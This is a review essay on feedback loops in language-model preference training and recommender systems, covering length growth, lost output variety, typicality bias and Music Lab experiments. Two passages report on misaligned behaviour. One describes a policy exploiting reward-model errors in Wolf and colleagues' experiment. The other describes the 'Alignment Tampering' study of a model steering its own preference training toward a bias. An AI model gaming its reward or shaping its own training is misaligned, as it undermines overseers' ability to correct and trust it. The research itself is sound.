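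*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the self-rewarding loop with a smaller but newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used a rule to control length. The rule picks the shortest of the answers with scores near the top as the winner and the longest of those near the bottom as the loser. The average length stayed close to 2,000 characters over four rounds. When the rule was turned off for the fourth round alone, the average was 2,063 characters instead of 2,005. In a version that also trained the judge, the same change gave 2,212 characters instead of 2,003.

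| Experiment | Judge | Length control | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Liu and colleagues | Frozen reward model | None | 1,376 | about 2,060 | not given | about 5,600 | |
| Liu and colleagues | Frozen reward model | Penalty from round 2 | 1,376 | 2,058 | 1,938 | 2,045 | |
| Yuan and colleagues | Policy itself | None | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | | |
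| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, ordinary self-rewarding | Policy itself | Shorter answer wins near-ties | 1,943 | 1,983 | 1,940 | 1,967 | 2,005 |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, with judge training | Policy itself | Same | 1,943 | 1,949 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 2,003 |

In the version with judge training, the judge itself becomes more biased. The model also compares pairs of its own evaluations and trains on the ones it prefers. It preferred the evaluation with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two evaluations gave the same score, a position bias, related to the order in which the model read them, grew from 48% to 88%. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left it less able to distinguish good answers from very good ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and report that its position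 bias hindered further improvement.

Some high scores were presumably deserved, but a jump from 63% to 98% in one round is hard to explain by better judgement. A self-judging model can become more biased when it is trained on its own choices, whereas a panel of people with a 55% preference for length doesn't become more biased because a model trained on theirs. Results from self-judging models are therefore a poor basis for predicting how human raters would behave over many rounds.

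Growth in length can also be less obvious than in these averages. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to mathematics with 72-billion-parameter models, and individual reasoning steps became longer while the number of steps fell.

### When new labels correct the reward model

Wolf and colleagues studied the case that the DPO experiments leave out, in which a rater with a fixed standard provides fresh labels every round. Their policy was Pythia-410m, a 410-million-parameter model. In each round, the simulated rater, a large reward model, labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy trained for 6,000 steps of PPO against a new, much smaller reward model. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds for each set-up except one, which had four seeds.

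The researchers scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions with both the small reward model and the simulated rater. If the small model's score rises while the simulated rater's score falls, the policy is exploiting an error in the reward model. This exploitation was severe in the first round, when the simulated rater's score became negative once the policy's divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the simulated rater's score stayed positive at similar divergences, however the researchers combined the labels. The gap between the two scores narrowed with each round, but most set-ups improved little after the third, and all of them still had some error after the fourth.

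Training each reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. Much of the benefit probably came from having more labels, since the pool held four times as many by the last round. A sample from all rounds, the size of a single batch, did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did about as well as using the latest one, though combining them worked better with 160 million parameters per model than with 70 million.

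The results depended heavily on the model each round started from. Restarting from the original instruction-following model was the most reliable choice, though it discarded what the policy had learned in the previous round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy instead, it exploited the reward model again in the second round and didn't recover, and the simulated rater's average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied, which gives PPO fewer different answers to learn from. Starting from a blend of the policy's earlier starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement, but couldn't fix the runs that had gone furthest wrong.

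The penalty weight was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 would lower the reward by just 0.02 points, and the penalty hardly restrained the policy in any of the set-ups. The failures are therefore weak evidence against a moving reference, even though the continuing policies were also penalised for diverging from their new starting points. The failures more likely came from the starting point and the accumulated training.

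Repeated training reduced the error in Wolf and colleagues' experiment but made answers longer and longer in the 2024 DPO experiments. The results are compatible because only Wolf and colleagues' reward model received new labels, which came from a rater that was correct by definition. Without new labels, nothing could correct Liu and colleagues' reward model when the policy began to write very long answers. Fresh human labels might have stopped the growth to 5,600 characters, since the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study rejected most padded answers.

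The experiment can't show what would happen to a bias in the raters themselves. The researchers didn't track length or any other feature of the answers, and the limit of 256 new tokens would have kept length from growing very far. They borrow a concept from research on prediction and call a reward model "performatively stable" if developers can train a policy against it, collect labels on the new answers, retrain, and get the same reward model back. A reward model that gives long answers exactly the 0.20 bonus that raters give them is stable in this sense, so retraining can settle on a reward model that contains the raters' full bias.

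### The missing experiment

To find out whether a slight rater bias grows, researchers would need to add a bias of known size to the labels, keep it constant over many rounds, and count how often the favoured feature appears in the policy's answers. None of the experiments above does this, but two studies from 2026 come closer.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) follows traits through repeated finetuning. An idempotent operation changes nothing further when repeated. In training without preference choices, amplification was rare. Two of the traits grew only with the smallest sample size, 30, and stayed level or faded with larger samples. This fits the theory, because a model that only imitates, without anyone selecting among its outputs, is not systematically pushed towards one feature. The paper considers repeated preference optimisation a more plausible route to amplification,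 but notes that users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies whether a model could influence its own preference training in favour of a bias. It tracks the share of biased answers over five rounds of RLHF. This share rose rapidly towards 100% in the first three rounds and more slowly in the fourth, and further retraining largely suppressed the rise in the fifth. By then, both answers in most new pairs were biased, so a smaller proportion of the labels recorded a preference for the bias.

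The exact calculations don't predict this slowdown. Pairs in which both answers have a feature provide no information about whether raters like it, so adding them shouldn't change the estimated reward gap. A real reward model with limited training probably learns a feature less well when fewer of its training pairs differ in that feature. This could slow the growth of a slight bias too. But answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the bias and quality were strongly correlated in this experiment. A preference for a feature unrelated to quality might behave differently.

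A cleaner test could reuse Wolf and colleagues' method. The simulated rater would add 0.20 to the score of every answer with some harmless feature, such as ending with a question. It would then choose between answers using Bradley-Terry probabilities, because always picking the higher score would distort the size of the bias. Runs without the bonus would show how much the feature's frequency drifts by chance. Wolf and colleagues changed two choices together: whether the reference is fixed or moving, and whether training restarts or continues each round. Varying these independently would separate their effects. The penalty would also have to be strong enough to affect training.

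If a feature starts in half of the answers and training reaches its optimum at β = 0.1, the feature should level off at 88% of answers with a fixed reference and appear in more than 98% by the second round with a moving one. If it levelled off well below 100% with a moving reference, a factor missing from the calculations would be limiting it.

The test would be affordable at this scale. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip for four rounds, so ten rounds would take roughly 88 hours. Eight set-ups with eight seeds each would need about 5,600 chip-hours, plus the time to evaluate the answers. It is uncertain whether a model of 410 million parameters would react to the bias as a current model does, and checking that would take far more computing time.

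## Loss of variety after preference training

Language models usually give a narrower range of answers after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. The extreme case is mode collapse, in which a model mostly gives a few kinds of answer where many would be acceptable. Raters who prefer familiar text could cause some of this narrowing, but a model can lose more than half of its variety before preference training begins.

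### How researchers measure variety

Two answers can share few words and still make the same point, so researchers measure variety in wording and in meaning separately. For wording, they count the distinct words and short phrases in a set of answers and adjust for the amount of text. For meaning, they convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and average the distance between pairs of embeddings.

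Other measures give an effective number of kinds of answer. A simple one is the inverse of the collision probability, which is the chance that two randomly chosen answers are of the same kind. A model that writes long and short answers equally often has a collision probability of 50%, and so two effective kinds. If one round of training raises the share of long answers to 88%, the collision probability rises to 79% and the effective number of kinds falls to about 1.3.

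Variety can be measured among answers to the same prompt or across answers to different prompts. A model with one fixed story for each prompt would look varied across prompts, but would give the same story each time a prompt was repeated. Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of variety in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced both kinds when models wrote summaries, but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

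Hamilton (2024) collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models for *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, kept using names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary, even when the prompt asked for a different kind of author. The three models differed in more than their preference training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

### Findings from recent models

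*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported evidence that different models also converge on the same answers. Its researchers prompted 25 models 50 times each to write a metaphor involving time, and described the results as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on 15 newer models, in which a language model recorded what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers and weaving in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. In 2,150 answers that the original researchers supplied, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. The answers therefore did concentrate on a single image, but they did not form two clusters. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

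The broader measurements of convergence are harder to interpret. The original study counted two answers as converging if their embedding similarity was above 0.8, and used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas also score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Without human answers to the same prompts, it is unclear how much of that convergence is unusual.

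Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after every training stage. Comparing only finished models doesn't show which stage reduced variety. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks. The Think version began with supervised training on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the resulting copy of Think and had further supervised training on more varied sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The RL-Zero versions skipped the supervised and DPO stages.

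Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Verbalized Sampling*, using poems by a 70-billion-parameter model from Tulu 3, another open family. The table shows how much each training stage changed the average distance in meaning between answers, as a percentage of the base model's average.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
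| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |
| Tulu 3, poems | −54 | −22 | not given | 24% after DPO |

Olmo 3 Think's stories lost variety in meaning but gained it in wording. The average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the measure of distinct wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The stories also improved, and a language model acting as judge chose them over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

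Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On mathematics problems 57% to 64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions 83% did. This correction can't be made for creative writing and questions of value, where answers can differ without being wrong.

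Character names provide a measure of variety that needs no embeddings. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, using several prompting methods. With ordinary prompts, two characters chosen at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, the rate expected if the model chose evenly among about 14 names. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most frequent names in all four languages. In the English stories, none of the most frequent names was among the 100 most popular in US records.

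### A preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that raters cause part of the narrowing because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias, and model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and therefore doesn't affect comparisons. Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. The reference policy's probability stands in for familiarity, because a model trained on vast amounts of text gives conventional phrasing a high probability.

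The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The analysis covered 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Each answer's average log-probability per token was calculated under two large base models, and a Bradley-Terry regression then predicted which answer people had rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had odds between 1.42 and 1.47 of being rated more helpful, or a chance of about 59%, almost the same as the 60% for an answer one standard deviation longer on Arena.

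Even among equally correct answers, those with typical wording may be clearer, and people may reasonably find clear answers more helpful. The regression also didn't adjust for length. Words late in a long answer are often easier to predict than words near the start, so part of this effect could come from raters' preference for longer answers. In four other preference datasets, the chosen answer was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs. Those comparisons didn't adjust for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

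Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good answers, the trained policy keeps the reference policy's order of likelihood but exaggerates the differences. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent γ is 6.7. If the reference policy gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, the trained policy would give them 94% and 6% of the time.

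This exponent is far too large for answers of ordinary length, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If both answers have T tokens, the exponent that matches the estimate is 1 + α/(βT). With 100 tokens, it is 1.06, which raises the 60% to only 61%.

The bias can still strongly favor answers that are more typical per token. If one answer is one standard deviation more typical than another, training at β = 0.1 would multiply its odds relative to the other by 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33. The estimate therefore implies a strong push towards predictable text, but not a collapse onto the reference policy's single most likely answer.

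### Asking for several answers at once

If training has concentrated a model on the most typical reply to each prompt, asking for several replies at once may recover the others. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. They reason that the most typical reply to such a request is a varied list, with probabilities close to the base model's. For poems, stories and jokes, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety of meaning as asking for one piece at a time. After DPO, Tulu 3's poems kept 67% of the base model's variety with verbalized sampling and 24% without it.

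Stating the probabilities may not always be necessary. People rated how much the two jokes in a pair differed on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 when the model listed five jokes, and 3.01 when it added probabilities. For poems and stories, a plain list helped much less, and adding probabilities raised the average by about 0.3. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling performed similarly to or slightly worse than asking for all the answers at once.

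The success of this prompt shows that a narrowed model can still produce many of the missing answers. It doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused the loss, because the prompt could help whatever the cause. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used cannot solve the problem alone, but they tested this mainly by suppressing the model's written reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

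### Other causes of lost variety

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL-penalised objective, which at β = 0.1 turns a 55% majority into an 88% majority, whether or not the majority favours familiar text. They argue that a trained model would use the same one of two synonyms nearly every time, even if people had no strong preference between them. People must still prefer one at least slightly, because an even split leaves the reference policy's proportions unchanged.

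That exception suggests a way to separate the effect of the objective from that of typicality bias. Researchers could take pairs of equally good answers and train one model on people's choices and another on artificial labels that split evenly. If only the first model lost variety, the raters' preferences would be responsible. To distinguish a preference for familiar text from other preferences, the researchers would then need to check whether the answers that became more likely were already likely under the reference policy.

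The RL-Zero models trained without a KL penalty and kept 93% of their variety, but this doesn't show that the penalty reduces variety. The optimal policy without a penalty would be even more concentrated, so training must have stopped well short of it. RL-Zero also skipped the supervised examples and the preference labels, and it solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

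A fault in the preference loss can also destroy variety, even when the labels are unbiased. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) studied losses that depend only on the difference between answers' scores. Training with such a loss can shift the model's internal state in the same direction for chosen and rejected answers. This hardly changes the difference between their scores, so the loss doesn't stop the shift from growing. If the shift raises the score of one token at every position, the model eventually repeats that token.

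Li and colleagues trained 17 base models to rank answers about driving, scoring each answer by its average log-probability per token. The output of fourteen models collapsed to one token or the forms of one word. Llama-2-7B ranked the best answer first in 99.5% of unseen cases, but almost everything it wrote degenerated into repeating the fragment "textt". Adding the learned shift to an untrained copy reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not, which is strong evidence that the learned shift causes the collapse.

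This fault is unlikely to explain most of the lost variety in chatbots, though. Standard DPO produced a shift but no collapse, even with three times the base amount of training. Olmo 3 also kept its varied wording while its meanings converged, whereas vocabulary collapse destroys the wording. The fault could matter more over many rounds, because it depends on how much training accumulates. Full-parameter training with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses average log-probabilities, caused two base models to collapse at the same tripled amount of training.

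Another possible cause is the chat template, the set of markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that these markers make stories and other open-ended answers less varied in meaning, even at high sampling temperatures, which make less likely words more common. The prompt's format may therefore account for part of the difference in variety between a base model and a chatbot.

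Supervised training appears to reduce variety more than preference training does. The Think model lost 62% of its variety while being trained to imitate two models, before any preference training. The Instruct model started from this narrowed version and regained some variety by learning from more sources. In Tulu 3, the supervised stage also removed more variety than DPO did. Hamilton and Mimno, cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, traced one recurring pattern, a character called Elias with a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

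DPO accounted for 23 of the 66 percentage points that Instruct lost, and 22 of the 76 that Tulu 3 had lost by the end of that stage. Human raters can therefore be directly responsible for only a minority of the narrowing in these models. Even DPO's share may not reflect human taste, since GPT models judged some of Instruct's pairs. Raters could have had an indirect influence earlier, because the models that wrote the supervised examples had already been through post-training and may have passed on its effects.

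The repeated names don't fit a simple taste for the familiar either, since readers presumably find Emma more familiar than Elara. Typicality bias could still favour Elara if base models already use it often in fiction, because the formula measures familiarity by the model's probabilities. Counting names in stories from the base model and after each training stage would show whether preference training made an already common name more common or introduced a new one.

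The remaining explanation is that models have seen too few examples. Suppose people give two answers equally often, and a model trained on a small sample estimates the first answer's share at 60% in one run and 40% in another. The errors average out, but the collision probability, the chance that two sampled answers match, is 52% in both runs, above the true 50%. Skobelev and colleagues show that small samples can also leave a model too varied, depending on its initial probabilities.

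Four small instruction-following models answered questions from three large opinion surveys. Before further training, three of the models had median collision probabilities (the chance that two answers to the same question match) 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as those of human respondents. After training to imitate more than about 3,000 human answers, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. With very few answers, one model first became less varied. On programming tasks, two of the four started out more varied than human programmers, and training reduced their variety toward the human level.

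These results show that imitating enough people can restore variety, but not that small samples caused the original loss. Skobelev and colleagues note that the concentration caused by the preference objective persists as preference data grow, so more data would distinguish sampling error from the effects of a shared preference.

### Separating variety from the reference policy

The KL penalty combines two terms. One rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers, and the other discourages answers that the reference policy would rarely write. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives each term its own weight. With τ as the weight on variety, the quantity to maximise is

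average reward + τ × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref).

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which grows as the policy spreads its probability more evenly. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref over the policy's answers. Setting τ equal to β gives the usual objective.

Raising τ flattens the distribution. The new optimal policy is the usual one raised to the power β/τ and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. In the 55% example with β = 0.1, increasing τ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the share of long answers from 88% to 73%. At τ = 1, the share matches the raters' 55%, provided the reference policy is evenly split.

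The ratio τ/β acts like a sampling temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, so unlikely tokens accumulate and the text soon turns to nonsense. Flattening the probabilities of whole answers keeps the best answers the most likely. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF with both DPO and their method, Soft Preference Learning, and compared how well each balanced quality and variety, pairing three measures of quality with three of variety. Their method gave a better balance than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings, and in six of them it beat every sampling method they tried.

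The extra variety helped when the model could make many attempts at a difficult problem. On the hardest school mathematics questions, with 128 attempts per question, Soft Preference Learning outperformed standard DPO by 10%. On easy and medium questions, standard DPO did best, and more varied models did worse when they had only one attempt. In open-ended chat, quality also fell once τ became large enough.

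This drawback follows from the formula, because the entropy term preserves wrong answers as much as minority tastes. When 60% of raters recognise the correct answer, standard training at β = 0.1 leads the model to give it 98% of the time. This falls to 88% with τ = 0.2 and to 60% with τ = 1. The method also does not remove typicality bias from the reward. Undoing an exponent of 6.7 would require τ to be 6.7 times β, which would also weaken the effect of real quality by the same factor.

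### What later raters can choose from

Raters can only compare answers that a model or a person has already written. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, emphasises that the choice of candidates limits which behaviours training can affect. Of the newer metaphors about time that used only one image, 85% used a river. If one model wrote both answers in each pair with those frequencies, 72% of random pairs would contain two rivers, and only 25% would pair a river with another image. A rater who prefers other images can't express that preference in most of those pairs, so slight biases towards features such as length decide more of the labels.

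Typicality bias also compounds with a moving reference. If raters keep finding the same answers familiar, the exponent for one-token answers rises from 6.7 after the first round to 12.4 after the second. An answer that began at 60% would reach 94% and then 99.3%. The growth per round is much smaller for long answers, for the same reason as before.

Rejecting one overused feature may not restore much variety. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model to avoid its 20 most common names, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, but most of the remaining repetition came from newly overused names. Gemma 3, for example, used Hemlock 44 times. The models also invented more names, and the share of characters in English stories with a name found in US records fell from 52% to 20%. Labels that penalise Elara could similarly remove that name but leave the next policy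 overusing another.

A more effective method was to ask the model for five sets of candidate names and reject those that had already become common. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4%. Generating the candidates separately from the story produced most of the improvement, even without the penalty on common names. Because raters can only choose among the candidates they see, this suggests that later rounds of preference training should offer more varied candidates as well as collect new labels.

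## What feedback loops in recommender systems have shown

Recommender systems suggest films, songs and products, and many learn from people's responses to earlier suggestions. Researchers have simulated this loop over dozens of retrainings and tested parts of it on thousands of people. Small early advantages often grow in these studies, but how much they grow depends on how the system ranks items and how often people follow its suggestions.

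### How unseen items stay unseen

A recommender ranks the available items and shows each user the top few. The user clicks on them, buys them or ignores them, and these responses become training data for the next version. The loop persists because the system collects no data on items that users never see.

A user who hasn't clicked on an item may dislike it or may never have seen it, and the record looks the same in both cases. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) call this problem exposure bias in their survey, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*. A system that treats every missing click as a rejection will rank unseen items low, which keeps them unseen.

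Suppose users like two films equally and click on each half the time it is shown. A system shows each film to ten people, and six click on the first and four on the second. Chance alone produces a gap at least this large about half the time. If the system then shows only the first film, new responses will bring its estimated click rate down from 60% towards the true 50%. The second film's estimate stays at 40% because nobody sees it again, so chance has given the first film a lasting lead.

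Ranking also exaggerates real preferences, since the most popular item takes first place however narrow its lead. Chen, Dong and colleagues define popularity bias as recommending popular items even more often than their popularity warrants, so it is a form of amplification in which the favoured feature is popularity.

Feedback loops can also make users look more alike than they are. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a toy example in which a film recommender trained on responses to its own suggestions wrongly infers that two users have the same tastes. A recommender that suggests films at random doesn't make the two users' recommendations more alike.

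### Simulations of repeated retraining

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, compared training a recommender once with retraining it repeatedly. They simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes, adding ten new items at each step. Every user chose one item per step, based on personal taste and the item's place in the list. An item in tenth place needed more than six times the appeal of the top item to be chosen over it. In one version, the recommender trained once after 50 steps and then ran for 50 more. In the other, it first trained after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90.

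Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users became by pairing each user with the one whose profile in the recommender was most similar. For each pair, they calculated the overlap by dividing the number of items both had taken by the number either had taken, then compared it with the overlap under ideal recommendations based on true tastes. When the recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, the overlap kept growing under every method except random recommendation, without a corresponding gain for users.

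This comparison may exaggerate the effect of repeated training. The recommender that trained once could suggest only items that existed when it was trained, and users couldn't take the same item twice. Its influence may therefore have faded partly because users had exhausted its best suggestions.

Some users also lost more value than others. Users who got less value from their items tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour. This fits the researchers' explanation that a simplified model of tastes serves unusual users badly. However, a correlation across users doesn't prove that growing more alike caused the loss.

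In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) ran three recommendation algorithms for 20 rounds, starting from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. One algorithm recommended the most popular films the user hadn't seen, one used the ratings of similar users, and one, called BPR, learned a personal ranking from which films people had rated. In each round, simulated users picked from the recommended list, favouring films near the top, and the system added the picks to its data.

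The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms, most steeply under BPR, while the share of the catalogue that anyone saw recommended fell. Mansoury and colleagues also give a short argument for why this happens. If recommended films are on average more popular than those in the data by an amount θ, then adding K picks to D existing ratings raises the average popularity in the data by

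Kθ / (D + K).

As the data become more popular, so do the recommendations. But the old ratings slow this process. If each of the 6,040 users added one film per round, the first round would raise the average by only 0.6% of θ, and after 20 rounds the new picks would make up about 11% of the data. The argument also depends on recommendations always staying more popular than the data. Even if they do, θ could shrink and the growth could level off.

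Women had contributed about a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes changed more than men's. Over the rounds, the mix of genres in women's profiles moved towards the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the simulation models changes in the system's record of people's tastes, not in the tastes themselves.

### When suggestions change users' interests

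Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, allow recommendations to change what users like. They call a loop degenerate if a user's interest in some item can move arbitrarily far from where it began. In their simplest version, each time the system shows an item,

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b.

If k is positive, any distance from the balance point grows. At k = 0.1, ten showings multiply the distance by 2.6. If k is −0.1, perhaps because the user tires of the item, ten showings shrink the distance to 35% of its original size. Whether the same recommender produces runaway interest therefore depends on how people respond to repetition.

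Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at a time and whose responses reinforced their interests. Even random recommendations slowly drove the user's interests to extremes. A recommender given the user's exact current interests did so faster than two methods that had to learn them by experimenting.

Adding a little randomness to the perfectly informed recommender sped up the drift, because the recommender sometimes found items that reinforced interest faster. Adding more randomness slowed the drift. A growing supply of new items stopped the drift for random recommendation and for a method that always tried unseen items first, but not for the perfectly informed recommender. These results describe what would happen if interests reinforced themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that studying this in practice would require a reliable measure of interest.

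### Broader baskets and narrower markets

A recommender can introduce individual shoppers to new products while steering all of them towards the same ones. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) examined this in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, using the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories. They ran seven recommenders for 24 simulated months and retrained them monthly. They varied the share of purchases that came from the recommended list (the adoption rate) from zero to 100%.

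The Gini coefficient measures concentration. It is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when a few items account for almost all of them. At full adoption, the average customer's coefficient was 11% to 35% lower than at zero adoption, depending on the recommender, so individual customers spread their purchases more evenly. For most recommenders, though, the coefficient for all customers together was higher, so total demand was more concentrated.

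The effects varied widely between recommenders. LightGCN, which learns from the network of customers and products, ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories, and the overlap between customers' purchases rose by 110%. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of the seven, reduced the overlap by 33% and left total demand about as concentrated as it would have been without recommendations.

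*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, changes the interpretation of the individual result. The study ran eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and on listening histories from the music service Last.fm. At the end of the two years, heavier use of recommendations again generally went with more even individual consumption. But at each adoption rate, individual consumption became less even every month. Heavier use raised the starting level of diversity but did not stop the decline.

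The decline also occurred at zero adoption, so recommendations can't be its only cause. When choosing for themselves, simulated users drew 40% of their options from generally popular items and another 40% from items they had bought or played before, which already favours repetition. The measure may also account for some of the decline, because it appears to count a user's whole history. Someone who buys coffee half the time may begin with one purchase each of several products, which counts as perfectly even. Coffee's lead appears only as repeat purchases add up, even though the person's tastes haven't changed.

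The finding about total demand is better supported. In the Amazon data, one recommender, SpectralCF, raised the Gini coefficient for all users from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. The effects were much milder in the Last.fm data. In both datasets, concentration grew more slowly over the months, which suggests that it would level off well before everyone bought the same thing.

The Amazon results also support the exposure explanation. The three recommenders that concentrated demand most covered only 2% to 7% of items in an accuracy test before the simulation, while the other five covered 39% to 71%. Low coverage did less harm on Last.fm, perhaps because even 7% of its 9,254 artists is more than 600.

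### Experiments with real people

The clearest experimental evidence comes from Music Lab, a website where people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 participants for two experiments. In each experiment, some participants chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, where they saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The first experiment displayed the songs in random order. The second sorted them by downloads, much as a simple popularity recommender would.

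In both experiments described in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), popular songs became more popular in all eight worlds. In the first experiment, the average Gini coefficient of downloads was 0.35 with download counts and 0.25 without them. In the second, it was 0.51 with counts and sorting and 0.20 without either.

Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Since the worlds began with the same songs and similar participants, early chance differences must have influenced which songs succeeded.

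Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Their evidence is that a model with this assumption closely reproduces the results. If they are right, the loop worked mainly through exposure, without changing how people judged what they heard.

Inequality levelled off during the actual experiments. When Krumme and colleagues extended their model of the second experiment to 100,000 listens, about 40 times the real number, the Gini coefficient reached 0.69. Differences between the worlds shrank by only about a third with social influence, but almost vanished without it, as random noise should when the sample grows. But people also downloaded 51 songs per 100 listens, up from about 39, because the download counts reflected quality as well as early accidents and led more of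 them to good songs.

*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment in which researchers reversed the songs' apparent popularity, so the least popular looked the most popular. Among 12,207 participants, the false popularity became real for most songs, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

People may correct some false signals more readily than others. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave an initial upvote or downvote to some of more than 100,000 online comments. Later readers were more likely to upvote comments that started with an upvote. Comments that started with a downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough extra upvotes to cancel the effect.

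Evidence from large platforms is mixed. In a controlled experiment at an online retailer, recommendations broadened individual purchases but reduced diversity across all customers, as in the simulations (Lee and Hosanagar 2018, cited in Barlacchi et al. 2025). In other studies that Barlacchi and colleagues cite, recommendations reduced the variety of music people listened to.

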